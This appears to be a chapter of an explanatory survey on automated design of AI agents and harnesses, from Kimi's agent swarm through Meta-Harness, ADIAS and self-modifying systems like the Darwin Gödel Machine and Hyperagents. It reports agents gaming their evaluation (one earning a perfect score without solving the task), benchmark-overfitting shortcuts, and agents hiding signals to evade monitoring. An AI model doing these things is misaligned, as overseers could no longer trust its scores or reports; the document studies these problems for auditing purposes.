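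*Kimi K2.5* reports that on wide searches, which gather many separate pieces of information, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The F1 score, which combines the share of found items that were correct with the share of correct items that were found, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The announcement adds that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests. These are the company's own measurements, and the speedup does not show that the swarm costs less to run. In the tariff example, the swarm still performs all 120 research steps and must also run the orchestrator. If the swarm does more work in total, that alone might explain why it finds more items.

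More importantly, these figures compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show that teams assembled at run time do better than a team an engineer designed for the same searches. The engineer's team might do well, because a wide search splits easily into parts.

People also had more influence on the swarm than the phrase "without any predefined subagents or workflow" suggests. Moonshot says the model learned from experience whether to work in parallel, but Moonshot's staff chose training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, rewarded the creation of sub-agents early in training and measured time in a way that favours parallel work. They also fixed the overall arrangement, in which one orchestrator directs all the other agents, and left the model to design the division of labour within it.

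Moonshot has since extended the approach. Kimi K2.6 can create up to 300 sub-agents and run 4,000 steps, and its orchestrator reassigns work when a sub-agent fails or stalls. Nobody could design a separate team of 300 by hand for every request, but some requests may not require that. A request to research 300 companies, for example, may need only one sub-agent design, used 300 times.

### Auditing a design and auditing a log

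When a company settles the design of its multi-agent system before deployment, an auditor has a fixed version to read and test. The agents may still behave unpredictably, but the team and its division of labour stay the same for every customer.

A swarm may have a different design for every task. The surrounding code and the orchestrator stay fixed, but the orchestrator is a model, and no auditor can read its roughly one trillion parameters as a plan. Each team exists only while its task runs, and only its logs remain afterwards.

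Suppose the electricity company uses a swarm for disputed bills. For one customer, the orchestrator creates sub-agents to check the meter readings, the tariff and the past payments. For another customer with the same complaint, it leaves out the tariff check. The second log contains competent reports on the readings and the payments, and no error message. An auditor will notice the omission only by comparing the log with a list of the checks every disputed bill should receive. If the company had such a list, it could have built the checks into a fixed design.

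Sampling the logs catches faults slowly. If the company handles 10,000 disputes a day and one in 1,000 gets an unsuitable team, ten customers a day receive a bad answer. An auditor who reads 100 random logs a day has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one of these cases on a given day. After 30 days the chance is about 95%, but by then about 300 customers have received bad answers. A fixed design that always left out the tariff would fail in testing on the first disputed bill where the tariff mattered.

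Logs also record what each agent did without necessarily showing whose mistake spoiled the result. The same difficulty led Moonshot to keep its sub-agents fixed. Logs leave out the teams that the orchestrator could have created but didn't, unless it recorded them. An auditor could rerun the same dispute with a different team to see whether the answer changes, but that would not show why the orchestrator chose the original team.

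Logs do have one advantage over a design document, which describes what should happen. They record what actually happened in a customer's case, so the owner of a fixed design also needs them to investigate complaints. A company can also keep part of a swarm fixed. Ordinary code could require a tariff check on every disputed bill and cap the number of sub-agents. An auditor could then inspect those limits before deployment and use the logs to review whatever the orchestrator remains free to decide.

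### When the record has several owners

All of this assumes that one company holds the complete log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, considers what happens when no single company does. It distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Reid and colleagues argue that when agents cross organisational boundaries, their interaction can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

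Suppose a customer tells a price-comparison service that she will move house in six months and wants the cheapest electricity. The service's agent asks the electricity company's assistant for its cheapest tariff but doesn't mention the move. The assistant offers a two-year contract with an early exit fee, and the agent accepts. The company's log shows that its assistant answered the agent's question correctly, and the service's log shows that its agent got the lowest price. Only someone who could read both logs would see that the fee might cancel the saving and that neither agent had mentioned this.

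*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep their own private information. Some of these failures, such as an "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, which came from agents that shared a workspace. Three categories in that older taxonomy, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent has its own history. A company that tested its assistant only alongside its own agents could therefore miss whole kinds of failure.

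Under agreed rules, the company and the comparison service could promise to share the relevant logs after a complaint. On the open internet, the company may not know who runs the other agent. Reid and colleagues also list dangers that sharing logs would not remove, such as messages between agents drifting into forms that people can't read, or agents hiding signals in ordinary text to evade monitoring. They selected the risks from current evidence but do not estimate how common each one is, so the framework helps a company decide what to look for more than how much to worry. An ordinary design decision could fix the problem of the contract with the leaving fee, by having the assistant ask how long the customer expects to stay before it offers a fixed term.

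## Programs that write agents and the software around them

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to write an agent's prompts, memory and checks as program code, test the result and try again. The model that does the agent's work usually stays the same, and only the code around it changes.

### How Meta Agent Search works

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search to show that a design agent could write whole agents, where most earlier programs had only reworded prompts. The design agent writes one Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer. Fewer than 100 lines of ready-made code give it basic functions, such as sending a question to a model. The search then runs in a loop:

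1. The archive starts with well-known hand-made agents. One reasons step by step, for example, and another has several copies of a model debate.
2. The design agent reads the archive and describes a new idea in words.
3. It writes the idea as code.
4. It reviews its own proposal twice to make sure that the design is new.
5. The program runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code fails, the design agent repairs it, up to five times.
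6. The new agent joins the archive with its score, and the design agent reads the enlarged archive before its next attempt.

The design agent is told to produce interesting agents as well as high-scoring ones, since a weak agent may contain an idea that a later one can use. Hu and colleagues saw this happen on the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The search ran for 25 rounds, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for the final test. GPT-4 designed the agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them. In round 3 the design agent came up with the idea of producing several answers, refining them and combining the best. In rounds 5, 11 and 12 it added varied feedback, reviewers for particular qualities such as simplicity, and simulated human comments. The best agent used all of these ideas.

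That agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-made one. Separate searches of 30 rounds on four other kinds of question gave these test scores:

| Questions | Best hand-made agent | Agent found by the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| Many school and university subjects | 65.9% | 69.6% |
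| Graduate-level science | 31.6% | 34.6% |

Both GPT models are now several generations old, and some of the gain came from working around their weaknesses. GPT-3.5 did best with elaborate feedback, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. A company that changes its model may therefore have to repeat the search.

Luck may also explain part of the ARC result. Hu and colleagues ran every agent on the 60 test puzzles and picked the ones that scored highest on them. Each agent made 300 attempts, five per puzzle. If 25 agents all had a true success rate of 10%, the best would score about 13% by chance. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the gap they found after moving the three best agents to GPT-4. Those three scored between 30.0% and 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-made agent.

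### Does the design agent learn from its earlier attempts?

The story of ideas accumulating over the rounds comes from reading one search after it had finished. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested it by changing what the design agent could read. In one version it saw every earlier design, as in the original. In another it saw only the seven hand-made agents that the archive started with, so each attempt began afresh. In a third it saw the seven best designs so far. These are the average test scores over three runs:

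| Questions | Best hand-made agent | Sees all earlier designs | Sees only the hand-made agents | Sees the best seven designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Many subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

All three versions of automated design beat the hand-made agents on average. But the design agent did worse when it read its whole history than when it ignored it. Most of that difference comes from mathematics, where results varied widely from run to run, so one or two bad runs may account for much of it. It is safer to conclude that the history did not help, since even the version that built on the best earlier designs did no better on new questions than the one that started afresh.

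El and colleagues also asked whether the discarded agents could be useful. A search produces dozens of agents, but only one is normally used. If some were good at algebra and others at geometry, a router could send each question to the right one. El and colleagues found that the agents mostly got the same questions right, especially when the design agent built on the best earlier designs. They acknowledge that this measure of overlap makes good agents look more alike than they are, but another measure showed similar trends.

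### When automated design pays for itself

A search costs money before the agent answers its first customer, and the agents it finds tend to cost more per question because they call the model more often. El and colleagues therefore compared agents by what each correct answer costs:

cost per correct answer = (C₀ + n × C) / (n × p)

where C₀ is the cost of the search, n the number of questions, C the cost of running the agent on one question and p the share it gets right.

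Take some invented figures. A hand-made agent costs $0.010 a question and gets 60% right, so each correct answer costs 1.67 cents. A designed agent costs $0.011 a question and gets 70% right, after a search that cost $10. Setting the two costs per correct answer equal gives

n = 10 / (0.010 × 0.70/0.60 − 0.011) = 15,000

After 15,000 questions, the hand-made agent has cost $150 and given 9,000 correct answers, while the designed agent has cost $175 and given 10,500. Both have then cost 1.67 cents per correct answer, and with more questions the designed agent is cheaper. If the designed agent cost $0.012 a question, it would never become cheaper, because each correct answer would cost 1.71 cents even without the search.

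In the experiments, designed agents broke even on two of the four sets of questions, reading and the many-subject test, after about 15,000 questions, but only when the design agent ignored its earlier designs. On mathematics and science, they didn't break even at any number of questions. Accuracy on mathematics still rose by about a third, from 38.4% to 51.8%, so the designed agent's running costs there must have risen by at least the same proportion.

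Two features of this calculation favour the hand-made agents. First, El and colleagues put their design cost at zero, which is fair for patterns that anyone can copy from a published paper, but not for an agent that an engineer has to invent. If the hand-made agent in the example had taken an hour's work at $60, the designed one would be cheaper from the first question. Second, the calculation assigns no cost to wrong answers. If each wrong answer led to a phone call that cost the electricity company $5, the designed agent would save about 50 cents a question and recover its $10 after roughly 20 questions. El and colleagues say their measure best suits work where a reliable check can pick out the correct answers.

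Newer evidence is more favourable, at least for routine office work. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated design agent to make a small model do the job of a large one. On a task that involved approving equipment budgets, the large model got 97.3% right at $0.22 a request, and the small one got 75.0% right with the same harness. The design agent gave the small model a fixed plan, removed tools it didn't need and added a check that stopped it from sending the same message twice. The small model then got 98.3% right at 8% of the large model's cost. This saves about 20 cents a request, so even a design search that cost $1,000 would pay for itself after about 5,000 requests.

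That was one of their best cases. They tried three small models on seven tasks, and the new harness significantly improved results in 16 of the 21 combinations and closed the gap with the large model in seven. It helped most when requests all followed much the same steps, so the electricity company could expect more from it on meter readings than on disputed bills.

### Letting the designer read what happened

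A design agent that has only the code and scores of earlier attempts can see that an attempt failed, but not why. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) adds traces, which include the prompts, the tool calls and the model's replies. Its design agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, has access to a folder with the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of these records, far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent searches the files as a programmer would. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files before each new proposal. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

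Lee and colleagues tested how much the traces matter in text classification, such as predicting the criminal charge from a case description. When the designer was given only code and scores, its median candidate got 34.6% right. Adding written summaries of what had happened made almost no difference (34.9%). With the full traces, the median rose to 50.0%, above the best candidate's score in either other condition. This may explain why the archive helped so little in El and colleagues' experiments, where the design agent also had no traces.

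The traces also let the designer diagnose its own mistakes. In one run, its early candidates combined repairs to the program's structure with a rewritten prompt, and all of them performed worse than before. The designer identified the rewritten prompt as the likely cause and tested the structural repairs without it. Later it switched to adding a feature while leaving the working parts unchanged, which produced the best candidate of the run.

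The finished harnesses did well against human work, though some of the margins were small:

- On three text-sorting datasets, the chosen harness averaged 48.6% on held-out questions, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-made one, and used less than a quarter as much text. It also came out ahead on nine datasets that played no part in the search, by 73.1% to 70.2%.
- On 200 unseen olympiad-level mathematics problems, a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points. An ordinary keyword search achieved most of this, and the new harness beat it by 1.3 points.
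- On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult jobs on a computer's command line, the harness completed 76.4% with Opus 4.6. The hand-made harness Terminus-KIRA, one of its two starting points, completed 74.7%, about one and a half jobs fewer. Another hand-made harness, ForgeCode, stood higher on the public ranking at 81.8%. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness came top at 37.6%, two points above the next.

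Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code and suspect that it depends on unpublished parts. Their own TerminalBench-2 figures warrant more caution than their other figures, because they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They say this is normal practice for a benchmark too small to split. They checked the code for anything specific to individual tasks, both by hand and with an automatic text search.

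### Keeping a list of faults

With Meta-Harness, the designer has to work out again each round which problems remain and what it has already tried. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a running list of faults, much as software teams do. Each entry has a fixed identity, a priority, a status, the evidence for the fault, and a record of every attempted repair and its outcome. A fault is active while the agent still shows it, tentatively fixed when it disappears from an evaluation, confirmed fixed when it is absent from two evaluations in a row, and regressed if it comes back.

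In each round, a language model examines the latest traces and updates the list of faults. The designer then chooses a few to work on and picks the earlier agent that offers the best starting point. It can rewrite any part of the code, but it may change at most three components, such as the memory or the planning instructions. This limit makes it easier to tell which change caused an improvement. If a designer alters ten things at once and the score rises by five points, some of the changes may still have lowered it.

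Jiang and colleagues compared ADIAS with five alternatives on tasks that take many steps, including customer service, online shopping and simulated household chores. The alternatives included Meta-Harness and Hyperagents, a program that can also rewrite its own method of improvement. On held-out tasks, ADIAS did 25.2% better on average than the strongest alternative. Removing either the fault list or the method that uses it to plan repairs lowered performance by up to 40.7%.

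The comparison may understate how well Meta-Harness can perform. Jiang and colleagues used the same model for both the designing and the work, in most tests the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and allowed ten rounds. Lee and colleagues had used a much stronger designer for about twice as many rounds, and they believe their approach only became practical with the coding agents of early 2026. A weaker designer probably gains more from an orderly list, because it is less able to find what it needs in raw records.

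Two evaluations are also too few to justify the word "confirmed". Each round uses 15 practice tasks, and an unrepaired fault that affects one task in 20 has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of 30 tasks.

### What an auditor would find

These programs leave more behind than most human designers do, but they don't all keep the same things:

| Program | Records | What an auditor can learn | What remains unclear |
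| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Agent Search | a description, the code and a score for each agent | which designs the program tried and how they ranked | why an agent failed |
| Meta-Harness | code, scores, traces and the designer's reasoning | what happened in a failed test and what the designer thought had caused it | which known problems remain, unless somebody searches all the files |
| ADIAS | code, scores and traces, plus a history of each fault | whether the designer noticed a fault, what it changed and whether the fault returned | faults that the designer never recognised |

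Suppose the electricity company's assistant gives a customer the wrong tariff, and an auditor asks whether the company could have known. Test scores would show only that the assistant answered 88% of the questions correctly. An auditor who knew where to look might find the same mistake in the traces. A fault list could include the mistake, with two failed repairs and the status "active" on the day the assistant went into service. But if the assistant promised a refund in a conversation that otherwise went well, the model that examines the traces might not flag the promise as a fault.

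In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the design agent keeps a different kind of record. It writes down general principles, each stating when an agent needs help, what to provide and how the agent should use it. For example, a principle might be that the harness should require a fresh check if an agent edits a file after checking it. The design agent must cite evidence from a practice task for every principle it adds or revises. Its harnesses scored 65.3% on new tasks with these principles and 56.4% without them. The principles would greatly help an auditor understand the design agent's reasons. However, the design agent writes a new harness for every task, so the auditor would have no fixed design to approve, as with Moonshot's swarm.

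Hu and colleagues argue that designing agents in code makes them safer, because people can read the code, debug it and control what the agent does. El and colleagues warn that complex systems are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment within automated design loops". The difference is partly one of timing, because people can read an agent's code once it is written, but during a search the computer runs dozens of programs that nobody has read. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by running the code in an isolated environment and inspecting it by hand. A person can inspect a few dozen short functions, but not the records of a larger search. Meta-Harness can produce 10 million tokens in one evaluation, which would take a person about 500 hours to read.

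After the search, an auditor needs to read only the winning program closely, which is where readable code helps most. But the auditor can't learn from the code how the model will respond to the prompts inside it, and can't rely on the names the design agent gives its programs. In the work of Hu and colleagues, the design agent named two of the best mathematics agents "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" and "Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop". "Multimodal" normally means that a system handles images or sound as well as text, but these agents handled only text, so neither name is what Flint calls a helpful story.

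### Designs that fit the test too well

A design overfits when it raises its score by exploiting quirks of the test that won't appear in real use. Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a model's parameters, since anyone can see a long list of special cases. They also expect coding models to favour sensible general methods over such tricks.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports many tricks. The clearest example came from running Meta-Harness with a very small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The harness grew from 66 lines to 503 and completed every task used in the search without ever calling the model. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are (such as tomatoes on the countertop or dining table) and fixed recipes such as using the fridge to cool things.

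Ding and colleagues tested how common this is by splitting each improvement into three parts. To measure the share due to overfitting, they removed the shortcuts from the new harness and recorded how far its score fell. To measure the share due to extra computing, they gave the original harness as much computing as the new one used, for example by running it several times and taking a vote. The rest may be a real improvement.

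Suppose the electricity company's original assistant gets 50% of its test questions right and the new one gets 70%. A reviewer finds that the new one gives a stock reply about a price rise whenever a question mentions March, because the sample came from that month. Without this rule, it gets 62%. The new assistant also calls the model three times per question, and the original gets 55% when it makes three calls too. Of the 20 points gained, 8 come from overfitting, 5 from extra computing, and at most 7 from better design.

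Ding and colleagues measured how much overfitting and extra computing contributed to the gains from three design programs, in 25 combinations of model and benchmark. In the 21 where the score had clearly risen, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. The results depended heavily on the benchmark. In ALFWorld and a set of mathematics questions, most of the gain was overfitting. Several harnesses had learned, for example, that the same answer option was often correct. Extra computing accounted for much of the gain in a test of creative writing, while a test of repairing real software showed more signs of genuine improvement.

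An AI following written instructions did most of this investigation, and a person approved its conclusions at two points. So Lee and colleagues are right that readable code lets people detect overfitting, but they seem to have underestimated how often the designer would overfit. Their text search for details of individual tasks would also miss a rule that fits the benchmark as a whole, such as a numerical threshold tuned to its average task.

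Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on what the owner wants. If a company's tasks followed ALFWorld's fixed wording, a 503-line program that never fails on them and needs no language model would be an excellent design, and Rudin would presumably prefer it, but it would fail as soon as somebody phrased a request in a new way. The fixed plan that helped a small model approve budgets is a milder shortcut of the same kind, and it is useful because the requests are repetitive.

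### What held-out tests catch

The usual protection is a held-out test. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) separates three levels of difficulty: the tasks used in the search, unseen tasks from the same dataset, and tasks from other sources. A harness that memorises individual answers will fail at the second level, and so will the March rule if the unseen questions come from other months.

Testing on unseen tasks from the same dataset does not reveal a shortcut that works throughout that dataset. In ALFWorld, for example, tomatoes are found in the same kinds of place in every task. Of the five harnesses that Meta-Harness produced for ALFWorld, only one did worse than the original on held-out tasks, although Ding and colleagues attributed at least 93% of every gain to overfitting. The same caution applies to the ADIAS results, since ALFWorld is one of its five benchmarks. Before it starts, ADIAS searches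 for public information about the tasks, which could include advice that works only on that benchmark.

Auditors need both code review and held-out tests, because the tests can also catch what a review misses. In two of the software-repair experiments, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra computing in the new harnesses, so the entire gain could have been a real improvement. But both harnesses did worse than the original on held-out repairs.

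Tasks from other sources are the hardest test. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, reran Meta-Harness on 100 programming tasks and then moved the result to a separate benchmark. Its score had improved on the original tasks, but on the new ones it fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. The new harness solved tasks worth 12.7 points that the old one had failed, and failed tasks worth 16.8 points that the old one had solved. In general,

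change in score = (1 − p) × r − p × q

where p is the old success rate, r the share of old failures that the new design repairs and q the share of old successes that it breaks. Here the new harness repaired 47% of the failures, and at that rate it could afford to break 17% of the successes. It broke 23%. For a system that already succeeds 90% of the time, the limit would be about 5%. The better a company's existing design, the less room an automated designer has for careless changes.

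Xia and colleagues designed their own method to break less. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes a piece of advice and the circumstances that should trigger it. It rejects advice that would appear in almost every attempt, or more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. For example, an early rule that the agent should fix any failing test was revised so that the agent would fix failures caused by its own change and report the rest. By their own measurements, the resulting harness raised the score on the new benchmark to 76.4%, repairing about as much as Meta-Harness and breaking far less. But with 25 or 50 practice tasks instead of 100, the score fell below its starting point.

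Even when automatic harness redesign improves an agent's results, spending the same money on extra attempts may improve them more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. On a corrected version of TerminalBench-2, three models averaged 68.2% with an ordinary harness and one attempt at each task. When the models made five attempts and picked the one they judged best, the average rose to 72.3%. With five rounds of automatic redesign instead, it was 67.4%.

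The designer had no correct results to learn from in that comparison. When Wang and colleagues supplied them, a single attempt with the redesigned harness reached 69.7%, while five attempts reached 82.0% if the correct results were also used to pick the best one. A company with a new customer question has no correct results to pick with, so the 82.0% overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. But Wang and colleagues also found that the redesigned harnesses helped little on jobs outside the search, which are the ones a company cares about. They tried only one design program.

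Redesign did much better on long games with unfamiliar rules. Wang and colleagues had the designer adapt the harness to each game during play. This improved results by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and by 11% on another collection, compared with repeated attempts under a fixed harness. The games leave a lot of room for improvement and give feedback at many points, whereas a command-line job mostly either succeeds or fails.

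Researchers have begun to separate search from testing in their methods. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) measure how well different models design harnesses, and they withhold the final test questions from the models until the search is over. In 111 runs with five models, they found much room for improvement. Xia and colleagues point out that in this benchmark a simple harness, after automatic improvement, still trailed OpenCode, a mature hand-made harness.

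As in any search, a requirement counts only if the score includes it. *MoMHa* (2026) searches for harnesses that do well on accuracy, safety and token use together, using 50 examples for the search and 50 hidden ones for the test. The electricity company could use such a method to penalise promises of refunds. But it would need a larger test, because even if the assistant made no forbidden promise in 50 hidden conversations, the company could be 95% confident only that such promises occur in fewer than about 6% of conversations.

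## Systems that redesign themselves

In Meta Agent Search, the design agent wrote dozens of new agents but stayed the same itself. Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which an agent rewrites its own code, in the hope that a better agent will also be a better designer. People then have to write only the first version of the designer. But a fault in one version can affect every version that descends from it.

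### From proof to testing

The idea is older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 in *Gödel Machines*, inspired by the logician Kurt Gödel's self-referential formulas. A Gödel machine starts with a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own program and whatever its builders know about its surroundings. Part of the program searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase utility and that it would not be useful to keep looking for a different one. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck on a design that is merely better than similar ones.

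Nobody can prove in advance that a change to a practical AI agent will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse the agent when it has to work in a different setting. The system described in the paper therefore makes the change, tests the result and records the score.

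Replacing the proof with a test gives up most of the proof's benefit, because a proof would cover every situation the axioms describe, while a test covers only the tasks in it. Test scores also depend partly on luck, and a search guided by them can get stuck because every small change to the current design may look worse than no change.

However, a proof would not have settled whether the goal was right. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006* (2007), describes the utility function as arbitrary and defined by the user. If the electricity company chose accuracy on billing questions as the utility, a Gödel machine would break the ban on promising refunds once it proved that doing so raised accuracy.

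### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one simple programming agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The language model inside the agent stays the same throughout. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, which holds the working agents made so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's logs from failed tasks and describes one general improvement.
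3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score and n the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the program is nearly three times as likely to pick it. This gives neglected designs a chance to lead somewhere. In one run, the line of agents that led to the winner twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent.

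Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in Python software, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. They also tried reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
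| The starting agent does all the redesigning | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the system always continued from its latest version, so one bad edit held back all the later ones. When the starting agent remained the designer throughout, the system still made about three-fifths of the full gain on both benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the agent becoming a better designer.

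Self-modification may account for the rest. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of those produced with the fixed designer. But the full run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-designer run about $10,000, so some of the difference may come from the extra spending. Zhang and colleagues think the higher cost is justified because the fixed designer's gains soon tapered off.

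All the scores in the table come from tasks that the search used. On the complete Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% rather than 38.0%. On SWE-bench, o1 could also read the official tests for the failed tasks when it suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code for answers copied from those tests and found none.

Testing the finished agents on other benchmarks and models is a better check. The agent designed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the starting agent, and with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent designed on Polyglot, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini during the search, improved on the starting agent by only 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points with two Claude models. Such small gains suggest that the design mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues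 count them as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models.

The improvements were ordinary engineering. The agent, which had previously handled whole files, gave itself tools to view and replace part of a file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Ding and colleagues would count this second change as partly extra computing. The improved agent performed about as well as the best publicly available hand-made agent with confirmed SWE-bench results, and worse than the best proprietary ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate harnesses on such benchmarks.

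### Letting the designer rewrite itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent still can't edit the step in which o1 decides what to improve. A person wrote the instructions for that step, and they are all about programming. The system also relies on the assumption that a better programmer will be better at redesigning itself. This is plausible for a programming agent, but an agent that learned to write better poems would not become better at editing its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, responds to a related problem by rating an agent's whole line of descendants as well as the agent.

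*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further by combining the design agent and the task agent in a single program. The team shares its first author and Jeff Clune with the earlier team. The design agent can rewrite the whole program, including its own instructions and methods. Its starting prompt only told it to modify any part of the code.

On programming, this did about as well as the earlier system. The score on the complete Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, without any instructions specific to programming. The team then ran 100 rounds on two other jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the reward functions from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. These are the median results on held-out tasks over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

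| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed designer | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The improvement in paper review looks larger than it was because the starting agent scored zero. It gave its answers in the wrong format, although its model may have been able to judge papers. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and got 49% right, so a fairer starting point would be about 0.5. The rise from there to 0.710 is still substantial.

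The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance, since five runs are too few to establish a modest difference. But the hyperagents did not need a person to adapt them to each job. On the robot task, the search rewarded them for making the robot walk forwards, and the final test required a new reward function that would raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always designed rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often designed ones that only made it stand tall.

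To test whether the design agent had improved, Zhang and colleagues moved the hyperagents to a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped the design agent from changing and gave it 50 rounds. Starting from agents that scored zero, the experienced design agents reached 0.630, while the original one stayed at 0.0. The score reached 0.620 when only the experienced design agent was moved and 0.100 when only the task agent was moved, so almost all of the benefit came from the design agent.

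Here too, part of the achievement was getting the answer format right, which the original design agent usually failed to do in 50 attempts. When Zhang and colleagues let an inexperienced hyperagent rewrite itself for 200 rounds, it scored 0.610, close to the 0.640 of the experienced ones. Experience therefore seems to have saved the design agents time more than it raised the final score.

The design agents had given themselves tables of past scores and a written memory. In one entry, an agent recorded that version 55 had the best accuracy on paper review, 63%, but was "too harsh". In others, the agent noted that version 66 accepted 94% of papers and got only 52% right, and set a target of rejecting 55–65%. These notes come close to a design rationale. Nobody had asked for a particular rejection rate, so the agent had given itself a requirement, though it may only have been a way to improve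 accuracy.

An auditor would have more to read than if the designer were fixed, because understanding why version 66 looks as it does also requires the version of the design agent that wrote it. Zhang and colleagues published their logs, including every code change, so an auditor can trace this for their experiments. They warn that future systems may change faster than people can check them.

Zhang and colleagues kept control of the evaluation, the tasks, the underlying language model, the number of rounds and the rule for picking parents, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep the runs comparable. In a separate experiment, they replaced the rule for picking parents with random choice and let the agents rewrite it. The agents' rules led to an average score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule, though these differences could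 be due to chance.

Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating progress. A designer that rewrites itself is also not necessarily the best one available. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, ADIAS beat Hyperagents and four other alternatives, although Hyperagents had little time to benefit from redesigning itself in only ten rounds.

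### Why the test has to stay out of reach

In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues discovered this by examining the agent's changes, and found that such cases were more common when agents could see the code that scored them.

A high score is evidence of a good design only if a bad design would be unlikely to get one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a designer proposes 1,000 repairs to the electricity company's assistant, and 100 of them work. The test passes 90 of these and 45 of the 900 that don't work, so two-thirds of the repairs that pass are good. If the designer can influence the test so that half of the bad repairs pass, 450 bad ones pass along with the 90 good ones. Only one in six of the repairs that pass is then good, although the company sees the same result,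 "passed", as before.

A self-modifying system builds its next version on the ones that scored well, so it can also build on versions that passed the test when they should have failed. Adding more questions to the test would not help if the designer could influence those too.

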